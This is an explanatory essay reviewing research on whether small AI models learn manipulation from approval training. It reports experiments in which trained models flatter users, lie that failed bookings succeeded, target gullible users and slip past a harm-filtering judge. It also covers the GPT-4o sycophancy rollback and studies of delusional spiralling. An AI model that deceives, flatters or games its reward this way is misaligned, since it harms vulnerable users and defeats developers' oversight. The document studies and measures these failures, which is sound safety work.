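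Someone who believes capability limits manipulation could reply that the model had presumably read plenty of bad advice during pretraining, and that safety training had only made it give such advice rarely. If so, the new training may have uncovered an old behaviour instead of building a new one. That is plausible, but it would mean that safety training, not a lack of capability, was holding the behaviour back.

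The result is not specific to Llama. Williams and colleagues repeated the training on three Gemma-2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and problematic behaviour increased significantly across them. Even a very small model can therefore learn harmful behaviour. They tuned the settings less carefully for these runs, so they treat the results as lower bounds. The less careful tuning also means we cannot tell whether larger models learn more harmful behaviour than smaller ones, since a difference between two sizes might only reflect how well the settings suited each.

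The training method doesn't seem to matter much either. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues trained the model to imitate its best-rated conversations, a variant of expert iteration. The results were similar, though training was slower and less reliable.

The habits sometimes also spread beyond the situations that produced them. A model trained only on action-advice learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and its average rating in booking-assistance rose from 2.91 to 7.68. But training on political-questions lowered the booking rating slightly, to 2.46.

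### Finding the users who reward it

In the experiments so far, every user rewarded the harmful answers. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy-talk, since many people would rate a difficult truth above flattery. They therefore ran versions in which only some users, as few as 2%, were gameable. They gave the assistant notes about each user, as a commercial assistant's memory feature might. The notes implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

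After training with 2% gameable users, the model behaved well with most users and badly with the gameable ones. Williams and colleagues tested it on two versions of a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife. Both versions had the same history and sent the same message, and differed only in their listed character traits. The model told the independent version that it was time to explore the root causes of his anger, but it told the gullible version to yell more often and said his wife should be more submissive.

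The selection rule probably explains how 2% of users could have such an effect. Before training, gameable users gave the model's responsible advice an average rating of 4.30, while other users gave it 6.79. Conversations with gameable users would therefore tend to fall in the bottom sixteenth, which supplies the thumbs-down examples. If all of them did, they would make up 32% of those examples (2 / 6.25 = 0.32). The update would then be based in large part on a tiny group of dissatisfied users, and it would train the model to stop giving people like them responsible advice.

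Targeting also makes the change harder to notice. When all the users in training were gameable, ordinary users' average rating of the model fell from 6.79 to 1.42, and a developer would hear about that quickly. When only 2% were gameable, ordinary users' average rating rose slightly, to 7.14, while gameable users' rose to 6.50. The average across all users went from about 6.74 to 7.13, which looks like a modest improvement. This model had probably learned the exploit less completely, since gameable users' average rating was well below the 8.61 reached when every user in training was gameable.

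The word "gullible" may have helped the model choose its victims, since a model that has read a great deal of human writing has some idea of what gullible people are like. Williams and colleagues tested this by making favourite colour the only difference between the two groups. Gameable users liked red, so their notes might mention a lucky red armband or a red stethoscope cover, while the other users liked blue. Half of the users were gameable in this test, which makes the pattern easier to learn than when only 2% are.

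The model learned to treat the two groups differently, and it learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the gullible and independent descriptions. Williams and colleagues suggest that describing someone as gullible may make a safety-trained model more careful, so it tries fewer harmful answers. The model's knowledge of people apparently slowed selection for the harmful behaviour when the gullible description was used.

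Selection tied the behaviour to liking red because that feature happened to go with higher ratings, not because liking red makes a person easier to manipulate. The model needed no theory of gullibility. This fits the KL formula from the previous section, because the notes about the user are part of the question the model answers. If encouragement earns a high score after "red" and a low score after "blue", the optimum contains a lot of encouragement in the first case and little in the second. The network only has to tell the two cases apart, and recognising a colour word takes hardly any capability.

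Other cues were harder to use. Williams and colleagues removed the notes and let gameable users' opening messages differ from those of other users. When the difference was fairly obvious, the model learned quickly. When it was subtle, the model struggled to tell the groups apart from one message, but did better after seeing the user's reply to its first answer. In another version, the opening messages were identical, so the model could distinguish the groups only from the rest of the conversation. In the subtle and identical versions, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, but so were 20% of those with other users.

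These mistakes give some support to the idea of a capability limit. A more capable model could presumably recognise a receptive user from fainter signs and would make fewer errors. Such errors would be the most likely to draw complaints, so a weaker model's targeting may do more visible damage but be easier to catch.

### Filtering out the lies

Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to veto harmful conversations before training, whatever rating the user gave. They tried a simple instruction to spot harmful answers, a long list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. In a fourth version, they kept the vetoed conversations as thumbs-down examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best.

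In the booking-assistance task, filtering changed the kind of deception. One user was considering a film festival but worried that the subtitles would be tiring. The booking tool then failed. The original model mentioned a technical issue. After ordinary feedback training, the model claimed to have found the information and quoted a price of $50 for a weekend pass. After training with the filter, the model agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested watching a trailer or a shorter film before buying anything. This reply still didn't tell the user that the tool had failed, and it gave them a reason not to ask.

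The judge failed to flag many of these conversations, even though it was shown the tool's error messages and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. It presumably missed them because gentle advice about subtitles looks harmless.

Subtler manipulation therefore does not require a larger model. The model had 8 billion parameters with and without the filter, but the filter changed which of its tactics survived. Nudging had also appeared in the unfiltered training, alongside outright lying, so the model could already do it. It was also easy, because the user had already expressed the doubt and the model only had to agree with it. This result is consistent with a capability limit, since a model that could lie but not nudge would have had no other tactic to use. But it means developers cannot assume that a small model's manipulation will be easy to spot.

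Filtering failed in a different way in therapy-talk and political-questions. The judge recognised and removed the worst conversations, but the model still learned to produce harmful answers by training on the borderline conversations that the judge let through. This is to be expected if training changes the model in small steps, because an answer can be acceptable in itself and still make the next round of training worse.

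### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues also ran the trained models through three public tests. One measures how far a user's suggestion changes the accuracy of a model's answers to quiz questions. Another checks whether feedback on a poem, an argument or a maths solution becomes kinder when the user claims to like it or to have written it. The third gives the model unfinished sentences and estimates the chance that at least one of 25 completions is toxic. Higher scores are worse:

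| Training | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy-talk with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking-assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political-questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Action-advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

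The tests detected that two of the models had become noticeably more willing to go along with a user's suggested answer. But the model that had learned to lie about bookings scored the same as the untrained one, and the model trained on action-advice scored better than before. The model trained with 2% gameable users did not score worse, which makes sense because none of the tests contained the notes that set off its harmful answers.

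The row with added safety data is the most worrying. Williams and colleagues mixed standard examples of safe behaviour into each round of training, and in some runs these made up as much as 75% of the data. This did little to reduce the harmful answers in therapy-talk, but it cut the sycophancy score for answers and the toxicity score by more than half. A developer who relied on those two scores would wrongly conclude that the safety data had worked.

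### Did the model plan any of this?

Williams and colleagues gave a trained model a private scratchpad to fill in before answering, to see how it would justify itself. The model had been trained on therapy conversations in which 10% of users were gameable. In one conversation, a man three days off methamphetamine asked whether to take a small hit to get through his shifts. When the notes about him said he was dependent on the chatbot, the model planned to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". When the notes instead described him as open-minded, it planned to help him avoid a relapse.

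Most of the scratchpads defended the harmful advice as good for the user. In rare cases the model wrote openly about exploiting someone's vulnerabilities. Williams and colleagues also tried a case with no room for a kind justification, in which thousands of doctors were certain that the drug would kill the user. In 19 of 20 attempts the model still recommended it. They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", by analogy with people who find reasons for what they already want to do. (RL is reinforcement learning.)

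There are good reasons not to take the passages that describe strategic manipulation at face value. Training had rewarded only the answers, which the model gave without a scratchpad, so it had never rewarded a written plan. The scratchpad instructions also told the model to state its goals and keep asking why it had them, which practically guaranteed that it would write down a motive. Williams and colleagues themselves warn that such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

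The booking experiments give another reason for doubt. The trained model typically invented booking information when it had no scratchpad, but with a scratchpad it stopped doing so and still didn't mention the error. Since writing a plan changed the model's behavior, the plan is a poor guide to how the model behaves without one. The scratchpads are compatible with a model that had learned a habit from ratings and could produce reasons for it on request.

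### How much weight the experiments can bear

The simulated users are the experiments' main weakness. Their instructions came close to specifying the exploit, so the experiments measure how readily a model finds an exploit that its raters are certain to reward, but not how many real people would reward it. A chatbot that praised heroin might well alarm a real addict. If most people reacted that way, a model would have to be more capable to win their approval with harmful advice.

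Some of the other help was built into the training environments. The booking assistant was told in its instructions that the user could not see error messages and would not know about an error unless the assistant mentioned it. It was also told not to give ticket details after an error, but the model gave them anyway, taking advantage of the user's inability to see the error. The booking tool failed every time, and risky choices in action-advice always turned out well for the user. If these outcomes had varied, the training signal would have been weaker and noisier.

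Williams and colleagues acknowledge much of this. Their best defence is the 2% result, which means that only a few users need to behave like the simulated ones for the problem to arise. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, which found related effects with human evaluators in lower-stakes tasks. Cost and ethical problems kept them from using real users. These reasons are understandable, but how often real users give gameable ratings remains unknown.

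The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten turns, expecting that longer ones might allow more elaborate manipulation. Training became unstable, and harm did not increase significantly compared with one or two turns. They attribute this to their training method. The experiments therefore provide evidence about quick tactics, but little about whether a small model could learn to manipulate someone over weeks.

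Later work has extended the finding more clearly than it has replicated it. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) groups it with studies in which flawed training examples or biased users led to manipulation or wider dishonesty. Those studies used other methods and found related results, which makes the general mechanism more credible but doesn't confirm the particular numbers. The same review mentions newer remedies that reward a model specifically for avoiding deception or have it monitor itself. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), which cites the 2024 experiments, examines how to measure and detect manipulation aimed at vulnerable users.

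*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) poses a more theoretical challenge. It makes a distinction similar to the one between selected and strategic manipulation, arguing that the training distribution limits "behavioral" deception, while only the model's capabilities limit strategic deception. If so, we should look for the limit on selected manipulation in the training data rather than in the model's capability.

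The experiments only partly support this. In the red and blue test, the training data determined whom the model targeted, down to an arbitrary detail. But the model that learned from action-advice to lie about bookings had gone beyond its training situations, and the trouble with subtle cues seems to come from a lack of capability. Both the data and the model's capability seem to limit what manipulation is learned, though in most of these experiments the data was the limit that mattered.

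### Simpler systems than chatbots

Recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or news stories that people see, are much less capable. Like the news aggregators mentioned earlier, they can influence people without writing any text.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a recommender whose developers judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve by learning what its users like, or through auto-induced distributional shift, where its own choices change who the users are or what they like. They call an incentive hidden when the system behaves as if it were absent. Changing the learning algorithm or the training regime can reveal a hidden incentive, and the system may then start to act on it.

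An invented example shows how this could happen without any gain in capability. Suppose readers click on calm stories 30% of the time. They click on angry stories 20% of the time at first, but each angry story they see raises that rate by one percentage point, up to 60%. A system that picks whichever story is more likely to get the next click will always show calm stories.

Suppose the developer instead compares two fixed policies by their total clicks over a hundred stories per reader. The calm policy gets 30 clicks. The angry policy is about half a click behind after ten stories, catches up by the twenty-first, and finishes with about 52, so the developer keeps it. The longer scoring period was enough to select a policy that changes people's tastes, even though neither policy contains a model of the reader and the comparison needs only two totals.

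In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue that systems optimised over long periods have an incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. They propose estimating these shifts before a recommender is deployed and restricting it to shifts that its designers consider safe. In their experiments, recommenders restricted in this way avoided manipulative behaviour and still generated engagement.

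The users in those experiments were simulated. Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to predict how users' preferences would respond to a new recommender, so their work is not purely an example of influence without forecasting. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) studied "user tampering" by recommenders trained with reinforcement learning. Williams and colleagues cite both studies as empirical evidence that such systems acquire incentives to influence people in harmful ways. Simulations can show that the incentive exists and that a learning system can act on it, but not how far commercial recommenders have changed anyone's preferences.

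### The minimum these studies imply

Language models seem to need only modest capability to learn harmful rater-pleasing. A model must write well enough for a user to take its advice seriously, and its answers must vary enough for some to please the rater more than others. Models with 2 billion parameters met both conditions in the Gemma-2 runs. To target particular users, a model must also detect something that distinguishes them. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model could do this when the cues were notes, colours or fairly obvious messages.

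The minimum size may be lower than these, because even the smallest model that Williams and colleagues tested learned the harmful behaviour. The true minimum is unclear, but it is probably close to the point where a model can hold a sensible conversation, if some raters reward harmful agreement. Evidence from recommender systems suggests that a much less capable system can still influence people, using words and pictures that other people made.

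More demanding tactics need more capability. The Llama model often mixed up its targets when the cues were faint, and these experiments produced no successful manipulation over a long conversation. A small model can learn to tell users what they want to hear and to use their own doubts to hide a failure. Williams and colleagues did not show that it can learn to change the mind of a wary person who wants an honest answer.

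## Does crude flattery already do serious harm?

Small models can learn to please simulated users, but real people may be harder to please. For the opposing view to hold outside the laboratory, flattering answers must harm real users, those users must reward the answers anyway, and training on their approval must make such answers more common. Most studies test only one of these claims. An accident at OpenAI in spring 2025 is relevant to all three, though it was not a controlled test of any of them.

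### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the updated model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". The news item *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a worse case, which it credits to Bloomberg: someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

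The second post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company trains its models. Several reward signals score each answer on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it, and their relative weights shape the result. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the model's memory of users and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

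An invented example shows how a change of weights could do this. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the primary signal gets 80% of the weight and user feedback gets 20%, the honest answer wins by 0.4 points. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points, even though the model's abilities are the same.

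OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the launch. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of the ones OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI launched it because the users' reactions were positive. By Sunday it was clear that something had gone wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

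The A/B test suggests that users reward flattery, but people may have liked the new version for other reasons. The evidence of harm consists of examples. The episode is most useful as evidence about training, because OpenAI changed what it rewarded and the same product became noticeably more flattering within one update. But several things changed at once, and OpenAI wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, went further and called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

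### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of sycophantic AI on ordinary people in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. They published the results in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that the person asking was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had disagreed. Participants read an answer that either took their side or agreed with the forum. One experiment also varied the answer's tone, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it.

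In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Hidden instructions told the model to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and justified or as the opposite. Afterwards everyone rated themselves and the model on seven-point scales. The table gives the estimated effect, in points, of getting the flattering version:

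| Outcome | Imagined quarrel, varied tone (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, varied source (801 people) | Real quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

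The effects on judgement were smaller but still present when the quarrel was real, perhaps because people already had firm views about it. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel, and they apologised or admitted fault in 75% of letters after the unflattering answer and 50% after the flattering one. Whether the answer was worded warmly or mechanically made no significant difference to their judgement of the quarrel. People who were told that an AI had written the answer trusted it less than people who were told that a human had, but it influenced them just as much.

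These experiments are good evidence that flattery changes what people think and intend immediately afterwards, and that people rate it highly. They are weaker evidence of how much harm results. The researchers did not check whether the real quarrels lasted longer, and they deliberately chose fairly low-stakes conflicts. The experiments also compared a model that approved with one that disapproved, so part of the difference may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version because people often took "neutral" answers as approval.

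*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a later set of experiments, compares a flattering model with one that offers several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. It reports the harm to human relationships that its title describes. Two of its studies also include a model that challenges the user, which helps separate the effects of praise and criticism.

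Advice of this kind is common. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The models ranged from ones with 7 billion parameters to GPT-5, according to the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The average endorsement rate for statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, was 47%, but this counts only answers that took a clear side, typically around a fifth of the total.

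Another of their figures needs more caution. On 2,000 forum posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The models had to reply with a one-word verdict, so random answers would have sided with the writer 50% of the time. The figure could reflect poor moral judgement as much as flattery. A high rate of agreement also does not show whether approval training caused it.

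### Can agreement feed a delusion?

A chatbot can do more serious harm when it keeps agreeing with someone who is losing touch with reality. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that his colleagues are plotting against him. He assumes the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with him if the plot is real as if it isn't. His odds start at 1 to 9 and double each time the chatbot agrees, so after five agreements he is 78% sure. If the chatbot would have agreed regardless, its answers gave him no evidence, and he should still think the chance is 10%.

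*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) develops this idea with a simulated user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Even this user can become confident in a false belief. Restricting the chatbot to factual statements reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, presumably because the chatbot can still choose which facts to mention. The paper also cites almost 300 cases of "delusional spiralling" that the Human Line Project has documented. The simulation can show only that this mechanism is possible, and neither it nor the collected cases can show how common the problem is.

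*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) supports part of the mechanism with an experiment in which real people tried to discover a hidden rule with help from a chatbot. The chatbot's default behaviour made them more confident without bringing them closer to the truth, much as if they had seen only evidence that confirmed their guess. People who got unbiased evidence found the rule nearly five times as often. The experiment shows harm to reasoning under controlled conditions, but a wrong guess in a puzzle is far less serious than a delusion.

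The field evidence comes from people who were much worse affected. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines about 391,000 messages from 19 people. Nine of the logs included invented scientific theories, such as theories of faster-than-light travel, and nine included discussions of whether the AI was sentient. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which appears to use the same logs, reports that 28.6% of the chatbots' messages and 15.3% of the users' endorsed delusions. A statistical model in which the chatbot and the user influenced each other fitted the conversations much better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user.

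That makes it less likely that the chatbots were merely echoing people who would have gone on the same way without them. But the analysis is observational, and something outside the chat, such as a worsening illness, could have driven both sides of the conversation. We also can't infer much about ordinary use from nineteen unusual cases.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened the conversations and another graded how far each might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. About 0.076%, or one in 1,300, had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The most common mechanism was flattering agreement rather than invention. In some conversations, the assistant answered claims of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED",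 and the user built on each confirmation.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations the user had apparently adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% had acted against their own values. Some users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. These rates are low, but at a hundred million conversations a day, 0.048% would be 48,000 conversations. The true rate could be higher, because people who suffer harm later may never return to tell the chatbot.

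Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, and a Claude model did the grading. Its grades fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test because there were only four levels. The study also had no comparison group of people who discussed the same beliefs with a friend or didn't discuss them at all. It is good evidence that harmful agreement occurs in everyday use, but much weaker evidence of how many people would have been better off without it.

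### Which harms do users punish?

The real user ratings are the most useful part of the Claude study for judging approval training. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. This held for potential distortion of beliefs, value judgements and actions.

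When harm had visibly occurred, ratings were still above average if the user had adopted a false belief, but well below average if the user had acted on the assistant's advice or moral judgement in a way that left signs of harm. Many of the users who had acted expressed regret, for example because they had sent a message the assistant wrote and felt it didn't sound like them. So users do give low ratings to some harmful answers, but a person who still believes a false story has no reason to press thumbs-down.

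We can infer only so much from these ratings, because they covered whole conversations, people who leave ratings may be unusual, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more sceptical answer. Cheng and colleagues partly address these problems by randomly assigning people to flattering or unflattering answers. The flattering ones still received higher ratings.

### From users' approval to the model's habits

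The remaining question is whether training turns these preferences into behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the same KL formula that gives the optimum of penalised training. Take a question in which the user has made a mistake. Let p be the share of the original model's answers that agree with the mistake, m₁ the average of exp(r/β) over those answers, and m₀ the average over answers that correct it. At the optimum, training changes the share that agrees by

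p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀).

Agreement therefore increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Suppose every agreeing answer scores β more than every correction. A model that agreed 30% of the time will then agree 54% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time will rise only to 2.7%. Training thus has very little agreement to amplify in a model that sticks to what it knows whatever the user believes. Greater knowledge might protect against flattery on factual questions, though it would help less in a quarrel where no fact settles who was right.

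The difference in scores starts with the raters' choices. A reward model can learn to prefer agreement itself only from pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Raters might favour the agreeable answer because it seems kinder, or because they share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. Users do this when they give a thumbs up or down, whereas a paid annotator usually judges someone else's conversation.

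They did test whether existing reward models prefer agreement. They added a user's wrong belief to factual questions, for instance by having the user suggest a wrong answer while admitting doubt. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers endorsing the mistake had a higher average score.

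Next they sampled several answers from an ordinary assistant model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Taking the best of more samples made the chosen answer more likely to be sycophantic on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less likely on the others. The assistant was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

This is the clearest evidence here that training on approval can cause flattery, because the researchers measured the bias in the reward first and it predicted which way the answers would move. But the evidence is narrow, because the questions had right answers, unlike most requests for personal advice. The reward models also favoured the correction on most of the questions, so training doesn't select for agreement everywhere.

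Anthropic's standard reward model gave a less alarming result. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test conversations designed to lead a model to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions, and sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Choosing the answers that the reward model scored highest did not substantially raise the rate of harmful ones. The reward model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, which may have offset the bias in users' raw ratings. But this selection did not substantially lower the rate either, and an average effect near zero could hide some conversations where the reward model favoured harmful answers.

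Users' fondness for flattery does not automatically make a model flatter them, because developers choose which ratings to use and what to weigh against them. The GPT-4o update shows that developers can get this choice wrong. OpenAI was revising an existing model, so the mistake did not require a new generation of more capable systems.

### Is visible harm correctable?

Defenders of a capability limit can accept all of this and still reply that developers can fix crude flattery. GPT-4o's flattery was so obvious that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company also promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release. On this view, crude flattery may harm many people before it is fixed, but a more capable model's subtle steering could continue for years because nobody would know to look for it.

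Some users do notice the flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who concluded that ChatGPT's praise was meaningless because it would validate any position. Some lost confidence in their work when they realised that the praise for it had been flattery. But others valued the validation, and some credited it with improving their mental health. People who write about a chatbot's flattery are also more likely than other users to have noticed it.

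Participants in the controlled experiments were less likely to notice flattery. Many described the flattering model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the live-chat experiment, Cheng and colleagues found that participants described the unflattering model this way about as often. They add in the published paper that, in one of the imagined-quarrel experiments, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective. The people most affected by flattery may therefore be the least likely to report it.

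OpenAI's quick correction also depended on users noticing a sudden change. People who had used ChatGPT on Wednesday could tell that it was different on Saturday. If the same change had built up over a year of small updates, each update might have passed an A/B test, and users would have had less reason to complain. This is speculative, but it is the obvious risk of relying on complaints to detect problems.

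Training a model out of obvious flattery can leave it flattering people more often. Suppose, for example, that 70% of a model's answers correct the user, 27% flatter mildly and 3% flatter grotesquely. Raters prefer mild flattery to a correction 60% of the time, but grotesque flattery only 1% of the time. In the usual kind of reward model, the gap between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other, so mild flattery scores about 0.41 above a correction and grotesque flattery about 4.6 below.

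With β set to 1, the KL formula cuts grotesque flattery from 3% of answers to about 0.03% and raises mild flattery from 27% to about 37%. Complaints would mostly stop, but total flattery would rise from 30% of answers to about 37%, even though the average flattering answer started with a slightly lower score than a correction. Raters objected to the obviously bad answers strongly enough to nearly eliminate them, while their slight preference for mild flattery made it more common.

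There is already evidence that milder flattery does harm. The flattering answers in Cheng and colleagues' imagined quarrels came from a version of GPT-4o dated November 2024, five months before the notorious update, and nobody had told it to flatter. The answers didn't call anyone a genius or celebrate hunger, and OpenAI's rollback was not aimed at answers like them. They told someone whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong that they were not, and readers became more convinced that they were not at fault and less willing to apologise.

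Developers could still correct mild flattery if they measured it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing agreement with users' mistakes. In the example above, the penalty would subtract about 0.3 from the score of every flattering answer. It is simple to calculate, but applying it requires a detector that can tell unwarranted agreement from fair support. The researchers warn that agreement is often implicit or lies in what an answer selectively mentions, and that training against an imperfect detector may teach a model to exploit the detector's mistakes. The filter that let through gentle advice about subtitles failed in much the same way.

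## Do more capable models exploit a flawed reward more?

The answer depends on whether we measure how often a model exploits its reward, how much intended reward is lost as a result, or how sophisticated the exploits are. Suppose a small model flatters the writers of 40 weak covering letters out of 100, and a larger model flatters only 10. The larger model exploits its reward less often, but if the small model overpraises dull opening lines while the larger one praises letters that omit a required nursing registration, applicants may lose more interviews because of the larger model. Its flattery may also be subtler, discussing the letter's tone at length and never mentioning qualifications. The three measures can therefore move in different directions as models grow, and most experiments include only one or two of them.

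### Larger networks in simple simulations

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used reinforcement learning to train networks in four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, a diabetic patient's blood sugar and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards and varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine cases, the intended reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five it fell abruptly at a certain size.

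In one traffic simulation, the intended reward is for short journeys, but the proxy reward is for high average speed. The network controls a car that has to join a busy road. Small networks learned to merge, which slows the other cars a little, while large ones stopped the car before it could merge. Suppose that if the car merges, all 21 cars travel at 22 metres per second and cover a kilometre in about 45 seconds. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 25 metres per second, and the average speed rises to 23.8 even though one car is stationary. But if the stopped car needs ten minutes to finish its journey, the average journey time rises to 67 seconds.

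Stopping a car is a crude exploit that even the smallest network could presumably have carried out, but the larger ones were better at finding a way to gain reward from it. In the epidemic simulation, the larger network did something more skilful: it imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. The reward it was trained on ignored the political damage of restricting people before they could see a reason for it, so the intended reward fell.

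Greater capability sometimes helped. Pan and colleagues trained networks to fly the plane in the game Riverraid, rewarding them for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and usually scored more points, which was the intended reward. A few networks, however, exploited a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level.

Pan and colleagues also varied aspects of capability other than network size. Giving the model finer control over a car's acceleration lowered the intended reward, while the proxy reward stayed about the same. More testing for infection, which gave the network more accurate information about the epidemic, had a similar but smaller effect. In Riverraid, longer training at first raised both rewards and then lowered the intended one. A developer who tracked only the proxy reward would have missed these drops in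 the intended reward.

These results show that greater capability can make a flawed reward more harmful, sometimes suddenly. Whether such jumps are true thresholds is a separate question. The networks were also narrow controllers that had not learned from human writing how people flatter or mislead each other.

### Overoptimising a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran a comparable study with language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the intended reward. They then trained other reward models to imitate its choices, and optimised a language model's answers to score highly on those imitations.

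At first both scores rose. With more optimisation, the imitation's score kept rising while the intended reward fell. Researchers call this overoptimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the regime in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true one. Under reinforcement learning, the intended reward followed the curve

R(d) = d·(a − b·log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The slope is zero when log d = a/b − 1, and the intended reward at that point is b·d. If a is 2 and b is 1, for example, the reward peaks at about 2.7 when d is about 2.7, and the whole gain has disappeared by the time d reaches 7.4.

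Larger reward models had a smaller b and almost the same a. If b falls to 0.8 in this example, the peak rises to about 3.6 and moves out to a d of about 4.5. A more capable reward model could therefore allow more optimisation before the answers got worse.

The answerer's size mattered much less. Gao and colleagues compared answerers with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from training, but its intended reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model, and the gap between proxy and intended reward was nearly the same. The researchers had expected the larger model to overoptimise sooner.

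This is some evidence that more capable models don't always exploit a flawed reward more, but it comes from only two model sizes. Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model strategically, and that the curves may no longer hold once models can.

Gao and colleagues' set-up also leaves out manipulation of the rater. The rater is a 6-billion-parameter model whose judgement defines what a good answer is, so an answer that would fool it counts as good. The experiment measures how far an imitation of the rater departs from that judgement. Manipulation exploits a different gap, between what raters approve of and what is good for them. Gao and colleagues name the omission of this gap as the main limitation of their work.

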